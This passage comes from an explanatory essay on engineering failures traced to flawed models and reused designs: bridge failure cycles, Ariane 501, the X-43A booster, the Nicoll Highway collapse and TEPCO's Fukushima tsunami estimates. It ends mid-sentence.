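In American Scientist in 2004, Petroski instead counted two footbridges as part of the cycle. The Passerelle Solférino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after opening in June 2000. Both had begun to sway sideways, and people who adjusted their steps to keep their balance made the swaying worse. The designers had not allowed for this sideways force, so the cases fit Sibly and Walker's explanation well. But neither bridge collapsed, and crowds had already made larger bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987,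 which does not fit the cycle.

Two years later, in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), Petroski wrote that the Millennium Bridge "could be interpreted" as the expected failure. He also asked whether the real one was late and still to come. A forecast that allows both readings is very hard to disprove. He was stricter about the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007. According to Brady, he excluded it because its connecting plates were too small, even though a deadly collapse would have fit his forecast more dramatically than two wobbling footbridges.

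The thirty-year interval is based on four gaps between five dates, which Sibly and Walker chose after the accidents had happened. With 143 accidents to choose from, a roughly even spacing is not very surprising. It is also doubtful that the Tay Bridge belongs in the series. Petroski himself notes that none of its spans exceeded earlier ones. Its designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, and the head of the inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". Those faults are enough to explain the collapse without an effect that had only recently become important.

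The idea that success leads engineers to stretch a design too far has more support, and the disappearance of the stiffening truss is a strong example, but the idea is of little use for predicting which bridge will fail. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) summarises the conditions Sibly found before each failure as longer spans, more slender designs, more confidence in analysis or lower safety factors. At least one of these is present in most periods of bridge building, including those that end without a failure. Because Sibly started from failures, his cases cannot show how often engineers stretch a design and the bridge survives. One survivor is the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, another light, narrow bridge of the 1930s that moved in the wind and the subject of Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*.

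## Ariane 501, 1996, and the X-43A, 2001: software and flight models inherited from earlier rockets

Two rockets failed after engineers reused parts and computer models from earlier rockets that had flown successfully. Software carried over from Ariane 4 caused Europe's Ariane 5 to break up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. On 2 June 2001, NASA lost its first X-43A research aircraft when a booster adapted from the Pegasus rocket went out of control. Neither flight had a crew. Both rockets flew a different path from their predecessors, and the engineers had not fully worked out how this would affect what they had reused.

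### A program that kept running after lift-off

Ariane 5 steered using an *inertial reference system*, which contained gyroscopes to sense rotation, accelerometers to sense changes in speed, and a computer that turned their readings into the rocket's orientation and velocity. It sent the results to the rocket's main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems, identical to each other, with one active and the other running as a backup.

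Before launch, while the rocket stands still, each unit must use gravity and the Earth's rotation to determine which way is down and which way is north. This is called *alignment*. Once the rocket moves, alignment gives meaningless results because the program treats the motion as sensor error. On Ariane 5, the alignment program still ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this use of the alignment program to a requirement for earlier Ariane rockets. If controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds, a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss the launch window. Leaving the program running for 50 seconds let them restart the countdown quickly. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so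 that the new rocket would have the same software as its predecessor.

During alignment, the program calculated a number called BH, or horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH increased with the rocket's horizontal speed. The program first held it in a 64-bit format that allows very large numbers, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can only be a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. The failure happened as follows:

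1. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, BH exceeded 32,767 in the backup unit. The conversion failed and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
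5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment program would have switched off about ten seconds later.

A backup protects well against random hardware faults. If each unit had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both would fail on only one flight in a million. But two units that run the same program on measurements of the same motion will fail together if the program is wrong. Ariane's engineers had planned mainly for random faults, so they specified that a unit should shut down after any error and let the other take over. The inquiry board pointed out that both units were still healthy and could have kept sending their best estimates, so the overflow destroyed the rocket only because of this shutdown rule.

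### Why the conversion had no protection

The programmers could have added instructions to handle values that were too large, but each check would have used some of the computer's capacity, and they were trying to use no more than 80% of it. They analysed all the operations that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they believed those values were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

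They were right about BH on Ariane 4, whose path during the first 40 seconds could not produce a value above the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. If BH is proportional to that speed, it would have been about 6,600 on an Ariane 4, a fifth of the limit, when it passed the limit of 32,767 on Ariane 5.

Even for Ariane 4, the engineers had not fully analysed what values BH could take after lift-off. Successful flights could not reveal this gap because the conversion works as well at 32,000 as at 6,600, then fails completely at 32,768. The engineers therefore had no warning sign like the eroded O-rings found after earlier shuttle flights.

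The project partners had agreed at several contractual levels to leave some variables unprotected, but the source code did not explain why. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the large amount of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. In the Columbia case, engineers recorded the difference between the debris and the test pieces, but the warning did not reach the managers. The Ariane engineers had no such warning to pass on, because the unit's specification did not state that the software was safe only on a flight path like Ariane 4's.

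### Tests with the real unit or the real trajectory

The supplier tested the inertial reference system rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the system's specification, so the supplier was not required to run such a test.

Engineers could have tested the unit realistically on the ground, using a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and artificial accelerometer signals to simulate its acceleration. The board found that this test would have exposed the problem.

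Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight. These did include Ariane 5's trajectory, but used software substitutes for the two inertial units. The original plan had been to include the real units, and the project dropped it in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units would already have passed their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce precise enough signals.
- Engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a substitute.
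- The real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made them difficult to connect.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It thought a less precise test with the real unit would have been better, since engineers could check the precision by calculation. Engineers instead tested the real unit and the trajectory separately. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

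### A model of the flight inside the program

The unprotected conversion was safe on Ariane 4 and became unsafe only when engineers reused the code on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed faster. By leaving out the check, the programmers were predicting that BH would stay within the 16-bit range. That prediction depended on the rocket's trajectory, so the program contained a simple model of the flight, and nobody had written down the conditions under which the model was valid.

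Checking the software against its specification would not have been enough, because the software did what the specification required, including shutting down, and the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. Finding the problem required comparing the software with the flight it would be used on. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check the range of every variable.

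### A Pegasus booster in thicker air

The X-43A was a 12-foot unpiloted aircraft built to test a *scramjet*, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. The engine test had to start at about Mach 7, seven times the speed of sound. A B-52 carried the first stage of a Pegasus, a rocket that normally launches satellites, into the air with the X-43A attached to it.

The Pegasus stage was too powerful for this flight. According to *Learning from Experience*, a set of case studies by the project's historian, Peebles, it would have reached Mach 10 if released at the usual 40,000 feet. Engineers could remove some propellant or release the booster at a lower altitude and speed, so that it would use up the extra energy in thicker air. They chose the lower release because they thought removing propellant would be a risky research project in itself. The X-43A Mishap Investigation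 Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) gives another reason, the limit on how much weight the B-52 could carry.

The lower release greatly increased the *dynamic pressure*, which determines how hard the passing air pushes on the rocket and its fins. If p is the air pressure and M the Mach number, the dynamic pressure is:

q = 0.7 × p × M²

At Mach 1 in standard air, dynamic pressure is about 620 pounds per square foot at 22,000 feet and 275 at 40,000 feet. The mishap board gave similar figures of 650 for the X-43A's booster and about 300 for a typical Pegasus. The booster therefore faced about twice the usual load near the speed of sound, where shock waves make the airflow hard to predict.

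The booster's motor ignited as planned, five seconds after release. At 11.5 seconds, the vehicle began to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second, and each swing was larger than the last. Fewer than four swings later, the motor that moved the rudder stalled. The right fin broke off half a second after that, followed by the left fin, the rudder and the wing. Safety officers ended the flight 48.6 seconds after release.

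### How modest errors used up the margin

The booster's autopilot measured the roll and moved the fins to counter it. If such a response is too strong, every correction overshoots and the next one has to be larger, as when a driver oversteers first one way and then the other. Engineers call the strength of the response the *gain*. The *gain margin* is how much the gain could increase before the swings started to grow. It is usually given in decibels (dB), and converts to an ordinary factor as 10^(dB/20):

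| Roll control | Gain margin | Factor by which the gain could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the flight | 8 dB | 2.5 |
| Required minimum | 6 dB | 2.0 |
| Prediction with corrected models | under 2 dB | under 1.26 |
| Point at which the swings start to grow | 0 dB | 1.0 |

The corrected models still predicted a stable flight, but only barely. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board could reproduce the accident only by accounting for all the errors and letting uncertain quantities differ from their best estimates. It examined 613 possible faults and found that eleven had contributed and three more might have.

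The models misrepresented the electronics and mechanical parts of the machinery that moved the fins, and understated how much that machinery flexed under load. The aerodynamic model was inaccurate because engineers had entered some wind tunnel data incorrectly, misinterpreted other results, and left out small changes in the vehicle's shape caused by its heat protection. Errors in the modeled mass properties, such as weight distribution, mattered less. The engineers also had not varied the uncertain quantities enough in their simulations to see how badly the flight might go.

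Suppose, as a made-up example of how such errors can add up, that four errors each make the real gain 19% higher than predicted. Any one of them would reduce the margin from a factor of 2.5 to 2.1, which still meets the requirement. Together they would double the gain (1.19⁴ = 2.0) and cut the margin to 1.26. Three more errors of 8% each would use up the rest (1.08³ = 1.26). The real errors did not combine this neatly, since some probably affected the delay in the fins' response as well as its strength. NASA withheld two of the report's eleven chapters, including the detailed findings, partly because of export controls, so outsiders cannot check how much each error contributed.

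Peebles's longer history, *The X-43A Flight Research Program*, describes one way an error could have entered the aerodynamic model between the tested points. Engineers added an X-43A to an existing wind tunnel model of the Pegasus, whose fins moved in steps of 5 degrees. To estimate the force with the fins at 2.5 degrees, they averaged the forces at 0 and 5 degrees. This is standard practice, but it assumes the force changes linearly between measurements. If the force at 2.5 degrees was really 60% of the force at 5 degrees, instead of 50%, small fin movements would produce 20% more force than predicted, and the gain would be higher.

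The project team tested the changed booster configuration in a wind tunnel, and the results suggested that the lower release was safe. But the team worried much more about separating the aircraft from the booster at Mach 7, which nobody had done with vehicles of such awkward shapes. It studied the separation with several wind tunnels, different computer programs and a full-scale ground test. Managers had decided to rely on existing Pegasus data as much as possible for the booster.

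A Pegasus flight in March 1999 had also given warning of trouble near the speed of sound. The rocket, carrying the WIRE satellite, rolled and swung sharply before recovering and reaching the right orbit. Engineers changed the autopilot and improved the models, and later flights were successful. Peebles writes that the standard Pegasus was also unstable near the speed of sound but accelerated through that range before it could lose control. The X-43A's booster, released at a lower altitude and speed, spent longer there. If he is right, the successful Pegasus flights showed only that the rocket could pass through that range before losing control, not that it was stable there.

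### What changed before the flights of 2004

NASA changed the flight path, the hardware and the models before trying again. Engineers removed about 3,350 pounds of propellant so that the B-52 could release the booster at its usual altitude of 40,000 feet, as Reubush, Nguyen and Rausch explain in *Review of X-43A Return to Flight Activities and Current Status*. They also strengthened the fin machinery and ran many simulated flights with deliberately cautious assumptions about uncertainty. NASA developed a separate simulation to check the results from Orbital Sciences, the booster's manufacturer.

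Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill, in *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, report eleven new rounds of wind tunnel tests. On 27 March 2004, the booster brought the second X-43A to Mach 6.95, close to the target of 7.08, and the scramjet worked. The third aircraft reached Mach 9.68 that November.

The mishap board had blamed both the models and the design. It found that the control system was unsuitable for that trajectory because the models had overstated its margins. The later flights can't show which problem mattered more, because NASA had fixed both and changed the trajectory. The engineers avoided most of the extra load by returning to the usual release height, so neither flight tested whether, with the corrected models, a booster could have flown safely from the original low release.

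Peebles argues that both flights would have succeeded with the original fin machinery, because the loads stayed well within the engineers' predictions. This suggests that the flight path mattered more than the strength of the fin motors. The best evidence against the old models is that the corrected ones reproduced the accident once the investigators allowed for uncertainty, although the investigators already knew what result they were looking for.

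Accurate models would probably have prevented the accident even without hardware changes. They would have predicted a margin below 2 dB before the flight, short of the required 6 dB, and the engineers would have had to redesign the control system or choose another trajectory. Reducing the gain might have been enough, since excessive gain was the main cause of the growing swings, but nobody tested that change in flight.

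### What a good service record is evidence for

If a guidance unit failed on 3% of flights, it would have only about a 5% chance of flying 100 times without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 100 such flights, engineers could therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3%, provided that the next flight is like the previous ones. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the inertial units would have failed practically every time, so another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have improved the record without making Ariane 5's first flight any safer.

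Both flight records were good evidence that the hardware in Ariane's inertial units was sound and that the Pegasus motor would ignite normally, as it did. But the engineers also relied on past success for a part of the system that the new conditions affected, as Sleipner A's engineers did after eleven earlier platforms.

The X-43A's problem would have been harder to find than Ariane 5's. One calculation of BH along Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have revealed the danger, if someone had known to do it, and so would a list of every variable with its old and new ranges. The X-43A engineers knew that their trajectory was different and had calculated a margin for it, but the calculation contained many small errors. A list of ranges would only have confirmed that the dynamic pressure was higher, and the engineers would still have needed better models and a larger allowance for error.

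Despite these failures, engineers have good reasons to reuse parts. The Ariane inquiry board presumed that engineers had kept the alignment feature because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Peebles considers the Pegasus the only practical booster for the X-43A, because a new one would have been expensive and unproven. Marshall and colleagues warn that a proven component may not suit a particular task, but they recommend checking it for each use rather than avoiding reuse.

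Replacing a part that works can be risky, as the stronger fin machinery showed. Engineers added a second motor to each fin, expecting a simple fix, but the new electronics sometimes locked up in testing and delayed the second flight by six months. They modified the electronics, and the flight succeeded. While preparing for the third flight, they saw more failures and realised that the machinery used on the second flight had the same flaw. They had no time or money to design a replacement, so they modified the electronics again and flew with them.

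## Nicoll Highway, 2004: a soil model that overstated the strength of soft clay

The engineers building a metro tunnel beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway had evidence that their model was wrong well before the excavation collapsed, because instruments showed its walls moving further than predicted. They refitted the model to the measurements, raised the alarm levels and kept digging. At about 3:30 pm on 20 April 2004, the walls caved in and four workers died.

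The collapse destroyed 80 metres of the excavation and left a crater more than 100 metres across, according to a case history by the engineer John Endicott. Six lanes of the highway sank by as much as 13 metres, though no vehicle was involved.

A Committee of Inquiry held hearings from August 2004 to March 2005. According to its summary in the Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), the designers made two critical errors. They made the walls too weak because they used a soil calculation known as Method A, and they made the joints in the steel supports too weak.

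### Two walls and nine levels of struts

The builder, a joint venture of Nishimatsu and Lum Chang, was using the *cut-and-cover* method: digging a trench, building the tunnel at the bottom and filling the soil back in. Two concrete walls about 20 metres apart held back the ground. As the trench got deeper, workers fixed steel beams called *struts* across it to keep the walls apart. The struts pushed against *walers*, horizontal beams along each wall that spread the force over more of the concrete. When the walls failed, the trench had nine levels of struts and was about 30 metres deep, out of a planned 33.

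The site was on land reclaimed from the sea around 1970, with soft marine clay under the fill. Create, an engineering magazine, reports that nobody had attempted a 30-metre excavation in soft clay before. It also quotes Endicott's finding that the clay had not finished settling under the weight of the fill. The water in the clay still carried some of that weight, which raised the water pressure by the equivalent of up to 3 metres of water.

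### Why soft clay is weaker when water cannot escape

Soil consists of grains with water in the gaps between them. Its strength comes mainly from friction, so it depends on how hard the grains press together. The water carries part of the weight above but adds no friction. Engineers therefore subtract the water pressure from the total pressure and call the remainder the *effective stress*. At a depth of 30 metres in soft clay, for example, the ground above might press down with 480 kilonewtons per square metre. If the water carries 300 of that, the vertical effective stress is 180.

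The *friction angle* describes how much friction this produces. At 24 degrees, a layer of grains begins to slide when the sideways force on it reaches about 45% (tan 24°) of the force pressing the grains together.

Water flows through sand so easily that its pressure hardly changes while a crew digs. Engineers call this *drained* behaviour. The gaps in clay are tiny, so water can take months or years to escape. The clay keeps nearly all its water over the few weeks it takes to dig the next few metres, which engineers call *undrained* behaviour.

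Clay that has never carried more load than it carries now has loosely packed grains. When the clay starts to shear, the grains would settle closer together if the water between them could drain. Because it can't, the water takes on some of the load, the grains press together less firmly, and the friction falls. The clay's short-term strength is therefore well below the value calculated from its friction angle and original effective stress.

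Stiff clay that once carried a much greater load, perhaps under soil that has since eroded, does the opposite. Its grains are packed so tightly that they must move apart to slide past one another. This lowers the water pressure and presses the grains together harder.

### How Method A gets the strength wrong

The designers used a finite element program called Plaxis. As STRUCTURE magazine (2021) explains, users can enter a clay's undrained strength directly, or they can enter its friction angle and cohesion, which describe its drained strength, and let the program calculate the undrained behaviour. The second option is convenient because the same inputs work for both quick and slow stages of construction.

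Method A combines that option with a simple, standard soil model. The model treats soil as an elastic solid until friction gives way, so it leaves out the tendency of loose grains to pack together and the rise in water pressure that results. In the model, the average of the vertical and horizontal effective stresses stays the same as before the digging. The undrained strength is then:

cᵤ = ½ × (1 + K₀) × sin φ × σ′ᵥ

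Here φ is the friction angle, σ′ᵥ is the vertical effective stress before digging, and K₀ is the ratio of horizontal to vertical effective stress. Engineers usually estimate K₀ as 1 − sin φ for clay that has never carried a greater load than it does now. If φ is 24 degrees, sin φ is 0.41 and K₀ is 0.59. The average effective stress is then 0.80 σ′ᵥ, and multiplying it by sin φ gives a strength of about 0.32 σ′ᵥ.

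Measured values for this kind of clay are roughly 0.21 to 0.25, so Method A overstates the strength by about 30 to 50%, even if the friction angle is accurate. For the strength to fall to 0.23, the average effective stress would have to drop from 0.80 to about 0.57 of the vertical stress as the water took up the difference, and the simple model cannot represent that drop.

The error changes direction in stiffer clay. The table compares Method A with a common rule of thumb, in which undrained strength grows with the 0.8 power of the greatest past load divided by the present one. Both columns give strength as a fraction of the vertical effective stress:

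| Greatest past load ÷ present load | Method A | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (soft clay) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 (stiff clay) | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Method A is therefore acceptable for short-term work in stiff clay, where it errs on the safe side, but years of safe use there don't show that it is safe in soft clay. The problem doesn't arise in sand, because the water drains and the friction angle gives the right strength.

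### What the missing strength meant for the wall

A simplified calculation shows where the error does most harm. Soft clay behind a wall pushes on it with roughly the weight of the ground above minus twice the clay's undrained strength. Clay in front of the wall, below the floor of the trench, resists with the weight above it plus twice its strength. Just below the floor of a 30-metre trench, there is no weight above the clay in front. Using the earlier figures, with a strength of 58 kilonewtons per square metre from Method A and 41 from a realistic ratio of 0.23, the pressures are:

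| Pressure at the trench floor (kN/m²) | Method A | Realistic strength | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from behind | 364 | 398 | 9% higher |
| Resistance in front | 116 | 82 | 29% lower |
| Net push on the wall | 248 | 316 | 27% higher |

The struts mainly carry the push from behind, which rises by only 9%. The wall below the lowest strut has to resist the net push by bending, and that push rises by 27%. The movement could increase by more than 27%, because clay deforms much faster as the load on it approaches its strength. The water pressure left over from the fill, equal to three metres of water or about 30 kilonewtons per square metre, would reduce the effective stress from 180 to 150 and the realistic strength from 41 to 35.

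The calculation agrees with the committee's finding that the model overestimated the soil's strength and underestimated the forces on the walls, although the real excavation was more complicated. For instance, it had layers of clay strengthened with cement grout, and the committee said engineers needed a better understanding of how such layers behave.

Early studies of the collapse, including a reanalysis by Andrew Whittle and Richard Davies, had to use simplified soil models, with undrained strengths estimated from empirical rules and from a probe pushed into the ground. High-quality laboratory tests became available only after the inquiry. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* took its inputs directly from those tests, and its calculated wall movements and strut loads were reasonably close to the measured values.

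That study's model, MIT-E3, also works with effective stress. Method A's mistake was therefore combining effective stress with a soil model too simple to predict the water pressure in soft clay, not the use of effective stress itself. The study took its inputs from laboratory tests, which left less room to adjust them to fit the known outcome.

### Refitting the model to the measurements

Engineers monitor deep excavations because they know their soil models are uncertain. Inclinometers measure how far the walls bend, and strain gauges measure the load in the struts. Engineers use the design predictions to set review levels, and they must stop and reconsider if a measurement reaches one.

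At Nicoll Highway, the wall movements repeatedly exceeded these alarm levels. The designers responded with a *back analysis*, calibrating the model by changing its inputs until it reproduced the movements measured so far. They then used the recalibrated model to predict the remaining stages of the excavation and set higher alarm levels based on those predictions. They did this twice for the section that later collapsed.

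Back analysis can be a good way to learn from measurements, but several different errors can produce the same movement. A wall may move too far because the clay is less stiff than expected, so that it gives more under any load, or because it is weaker, so that it is closer to failing. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a wall's movement in millimetres is 10 × load ÷ (1 − load ÷ strength). The designers assume a strength of 15, but the true value is 10. When the load reaches 6, they measure 150 mm instead of the predicted 100. They decide that the soil is less stiff than they thought and multiply all their predictions by 1.5:

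| Load | Original prediction | Refitted prediction | True movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 mm | 56 mm | 43 mm |
| 6 | 100 mm | 150 mm | 150 mm |
| 9 | 225 mm | 338 mm | 900 mm |

The refitted model is exactly right at a load of 6 but badly wrong at 9, because it still contains the wrong strength. The designers could have discovered this by checking the refitted model against the measurement at a load of 3, where it overstates the movement. A real back analysis has many more inputs to adjust, which makes a misleading match easier to produce.

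Refitting also removed the gap between the measured and predicted movements, which had shown that the design calculation was wrong. The higher alarm levels then allowed the wall to move further before anyone had to reconsider. The designers had strong reason to doubt the clay strength they had assumed when they designed the wall.

The Singapore government summary calls both back analyses "geotechnically flawed" and warns against turning back analysis into a "curve fitting exercise" to justify continuing work. Although the second analysis was flawed, all the experts at the inquiry agreed that it gave enough reason to stop work in that section. The project team nevertheless continued the work there.

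There were also warning signs at the site between March 2003 and the collapse: walers and stiffening plates buckled in parts of the project, the ground settled, and soil and water came through cracks in the walls. The committee found that the builder applied standard repairs without finding out why each problem had occurred. Nobody read the inclinometers at key places daily during critical periods, and nobody ordered work to stop. The Land Transport Authority, the project's owner, had also made one person both project director, with a schedule to keep, and the official responsible for supervising the structural work and halting it if it was unsafe.

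### The joints at the ninth level

The collapse began where the struts met the walers on the ninth and lowest level. The designers had overestimated how much force these joints could take, and the builders weakened them further by departing from the design. The committee concluded that together these faults left the strut and waler system about 50% weaker than it should have been, which would eliminate the margin in a system designed with a safety factor of 2.

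The strut gauges gave little warning of this. According to World Construction Network, the measured loads were well within the supposed capacity of the struts until the day of the collapse. The gauges measured the force in each strut but not whether the joint at its end could withstand that force. On the morning of 20 April, people on site saw a joint begin to distort about 12 metres from the section with the gauges. About two hours later, the 11 am readings showed that the load had dropped sharply on the ninth level and risen on the eighth, as the higher struts took on the load. Workers heard loud noises from the struts for six hours before the walls fell.

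### How much the soil model explains

As at Sleipner, two errors acted together, but the faulty joints probably contributed more to starting the collapse than the soil model did. In the simplified calculation, the soil error raises the load on the struts by about 9%, while the faults in the joints halved the load the system could carry. If the designers had corrected only the soil model, they would have specified somewhat stronger struts, but the joints would probably still have been far too weak. The measured strut loads support this view, because the joints failed under forces that a properly built system should have withstood.

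The soil model matters more in explaining why the failure spread. When the ninth level of struts gave way, the walls and the remaining struts had to carry its load, and the committee found that they could not. Walls designed for the clay's real strength would have been stronger and might have held long enough for the workers to get out. The committee recommended that such designs have enough spare capacity to survive the failure of any one part.

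The model also mattered because its errors had shown up months earlier as excessive wall movement. A proper review of the wall measurements might have led the engineers to check the rest of the design, including the joints, while they still had time to strengthen it. World Construction Network reports that the experts agreed nothing practical could have been done at 9:15 on the morning of the collapse, when the first joint was seen to distort.

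## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: tsunami heights calculated from the historical record

At Nicoll Highway, instruments showed for months that the model was wrong. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, had no such readings to check its prediction of the highest tsunami the plant would face. Large tsunamis are so rare on that coast that only a wave higher than predicted, or traces of an old one, could show that the prediction was too low.

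On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, struck off the coast. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started when the plant lost outside power. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 13 metres high reached the site. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, water 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep surrounded the buildings of Units 1 to 4. The tsunami knocked out every generator but one, along with the pumps that cooled the reactors with seawater, and three reactors melted down.

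TEPCO's official estimate of the highest possible tsunami was 6.1 metres. In 2008, its engineers calculated 15.7 metres using the same kind of simulation but a different assumption about where earthquakes could happen. Both heights are measured from a reference level, slightly below average sea level, at the nearby port of Onahama. Measured from the same level, the ground was at 10 metres around Units 1 to 4 and at 4 metres around their seawater pumps.

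### The method of 2002

When TEPCO applied to build the plant in 1966, it set the design tsunami height at 3.1 metres. This was the level the sea had reached at Onahama, 50 km to the south, after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* explains that engineers elsewhere also used historical records in the 1960s, but normally added an allowance for rarer events, which TEPCO did not do.

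Engineers later learned to simulate tsunamis on computers. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) became the standard way to do this for nuclear plants. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers choose a historical tsunami that strongly affected the site. They adjust a model of the earthquake behind it until the simulation reproduces the wave heights recorded along the coast.
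2. They divide the sea floor into zones and assign each one a standard earthquake, normally as strong as the largest in that zone's historical record.
3. They vary the position, depth and angles of each fault and simulate the tsunami every time.
4. They take the highest wave at the plant and add the average high tide.
5. They check that the result exceeds the historical tsunamis at the site.

The model treats a fault as a rectangle of length L and width W, along which the rock slips by a distance D. If μ is the stiffness of the rock, the size of the earthquake is:

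M₀ = μ × L × W × D

The magnitude is a logarithmic measure of M₀, so an increase of one unit means M₀ is about 32 times larger. The simulation starts with the sea surface in the shape of the deformed sea floor, then calculates how the wave travels to the coast.

To test the fit in the first step, engineers divide each recorded height by the calculated one. The geometric mean of these ratios, K, must be between 0.95 and 1.05, and their geometric spread, κ, must be below 1.45. Suppose people recorded waves of 4, 6 and 10 metres at three places where the simulation gives 5, 6 and 8. The ratios are 0.8, 1 and 1.25, so K is 1.0 and κ is 1.2, and the model passes.

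TEPCO ran 145 simulations in 2002. The highest wave, 5.7 metres, came from a version of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima in which TEPCO rounded the magnitude up from 7.9 to 8.

### A tested simulation and an untested list of earthquakes

K and κ measure how well the simulation reproduces the waves from a known earthquake, not whether a zone might produce a larger earthquake than any on record. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers assumed that the largest earthquake "would have already occurred" where earthquakes had struck repeatedly along the plate boundaries. Varying the faults did not test this assumption, because the engineers changed the faults' positions and angles but did not directly allow for a higher magnitude. The final check did not test it either, because it compared the result with the same historical record.

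The society's list of scenarios was too narrow. Its most important omission was a large earthquake off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. It included such earthquakes further north, in 1896, and further south, in 1677, but none in between. It also left out the Jogan tsunami of 869, because little was known about its source.

The IAEA gives the heights for four plants on the same coast, though those for Tokai use a slightly different reference level:

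| Plant | Height from the 2002 method | Tsunami height in 2011 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13.8 m | 0.2 m |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 5.7 m | 13.1 m | 7.4 m |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 m | 9.1 m | 3.9 m |
| Tokai Daini | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 0.5 m |

The tsunami was higher than predicted at all four plants, but only slightly at Onagawa, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, where the historical record included much larger tsunamis. This suggests that the list of earthquakes was the main problem. The close prediction at Onagawa was partly luck, though, because the engineers there had simulated a different earthquake from the one that happened.

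The 2002 method also did not explicitly account for the possibility that separate groups of waves from different parts of a fault could arrive at almost the same moment and reinforce one another. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, but not at Fukushima Daini, where the peaks did not coincide.

### How little 400 years can show

The oldest tsunami heights that the IAEA lists for this coast date from 1611, 400 years before the accident. Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that TEPCO and the regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years.

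Suppose that such a tsunami has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The chance that a 400-year record contains none is:

0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 0.67

Even if the danger was real, there was a two in three chance that the record would be empty, compared with certainty if there was no danger. An empty record is therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the coast is safe as when it is not, which makes it very weak evidence of safety. Engineers would need about 3,000 years of records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such tsunami.

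The 2002 method required even more from the record, because it assumed that every zone had already had its largest earthquake. There were eight zones along the trenches off northern Japan. If each could independently produce an exceptional earthquake once in 1,000 years, the chance that all eight had done so within 400 years would be 0.33⁸, or about 1 in 7,000.

Earthquakes may come more regularly than this calculation assumes, since strain builds up between them. But even if they came exactly every 1,000 years, a 400-year record would still have a 60% chance of containing none. In that case, the long gap since 869 would also have been a reason to expect another one soon.

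A tsunami with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year has about a 4% chance of occurring during a plant's 40-year working life, which is a high risk for a nuclear plant. The IAEA suggests considering events that recur about once in 10,000 years, which have a 0.4% chance of occurring in the same period.

### The calculation of 2008

In 2002, the year the civil engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench. The Headquarters said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso in the south, including off Fukushima.

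The civil engineers and the government's seismologists read the same history differently. The engineers treated the empty section off Fukushima as a separate zone with its own record, while the seismologists treated the trench as one region whose parts might all behave alike. The seismologists' reading makes better use of a short record. As a rough illustration, if the trench had four sections and two of them had large earthquakes in 400 years, each section would have one every 800 years on average. Any given section would then have a 61% chance of going 400 years without one, so the gap off Fukushima would need no special explanation. The seismologists could still have been wrong if the plates slid past each other more smoothly off Fukushima.

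In 2006, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. While deciding how to treat the long-term assessment in this review, TEPCO ran a trial calculation in April and May 2008. The assessment did not specify a fault model, so the engineers used the one for the 1896 earthquake and moved it south. In the civil engineers' tables, that fault slipped 9.7 metres, compared with 2.3 metres for the 1938 earthquake that had determined the height calculated in 2002.

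TEPCO later tried a proposed model of the Jogan earthquake as well. One of the scientists behind it, Kenji Satake, had been on the committee that wrote the 2002 method. The full sequence was:

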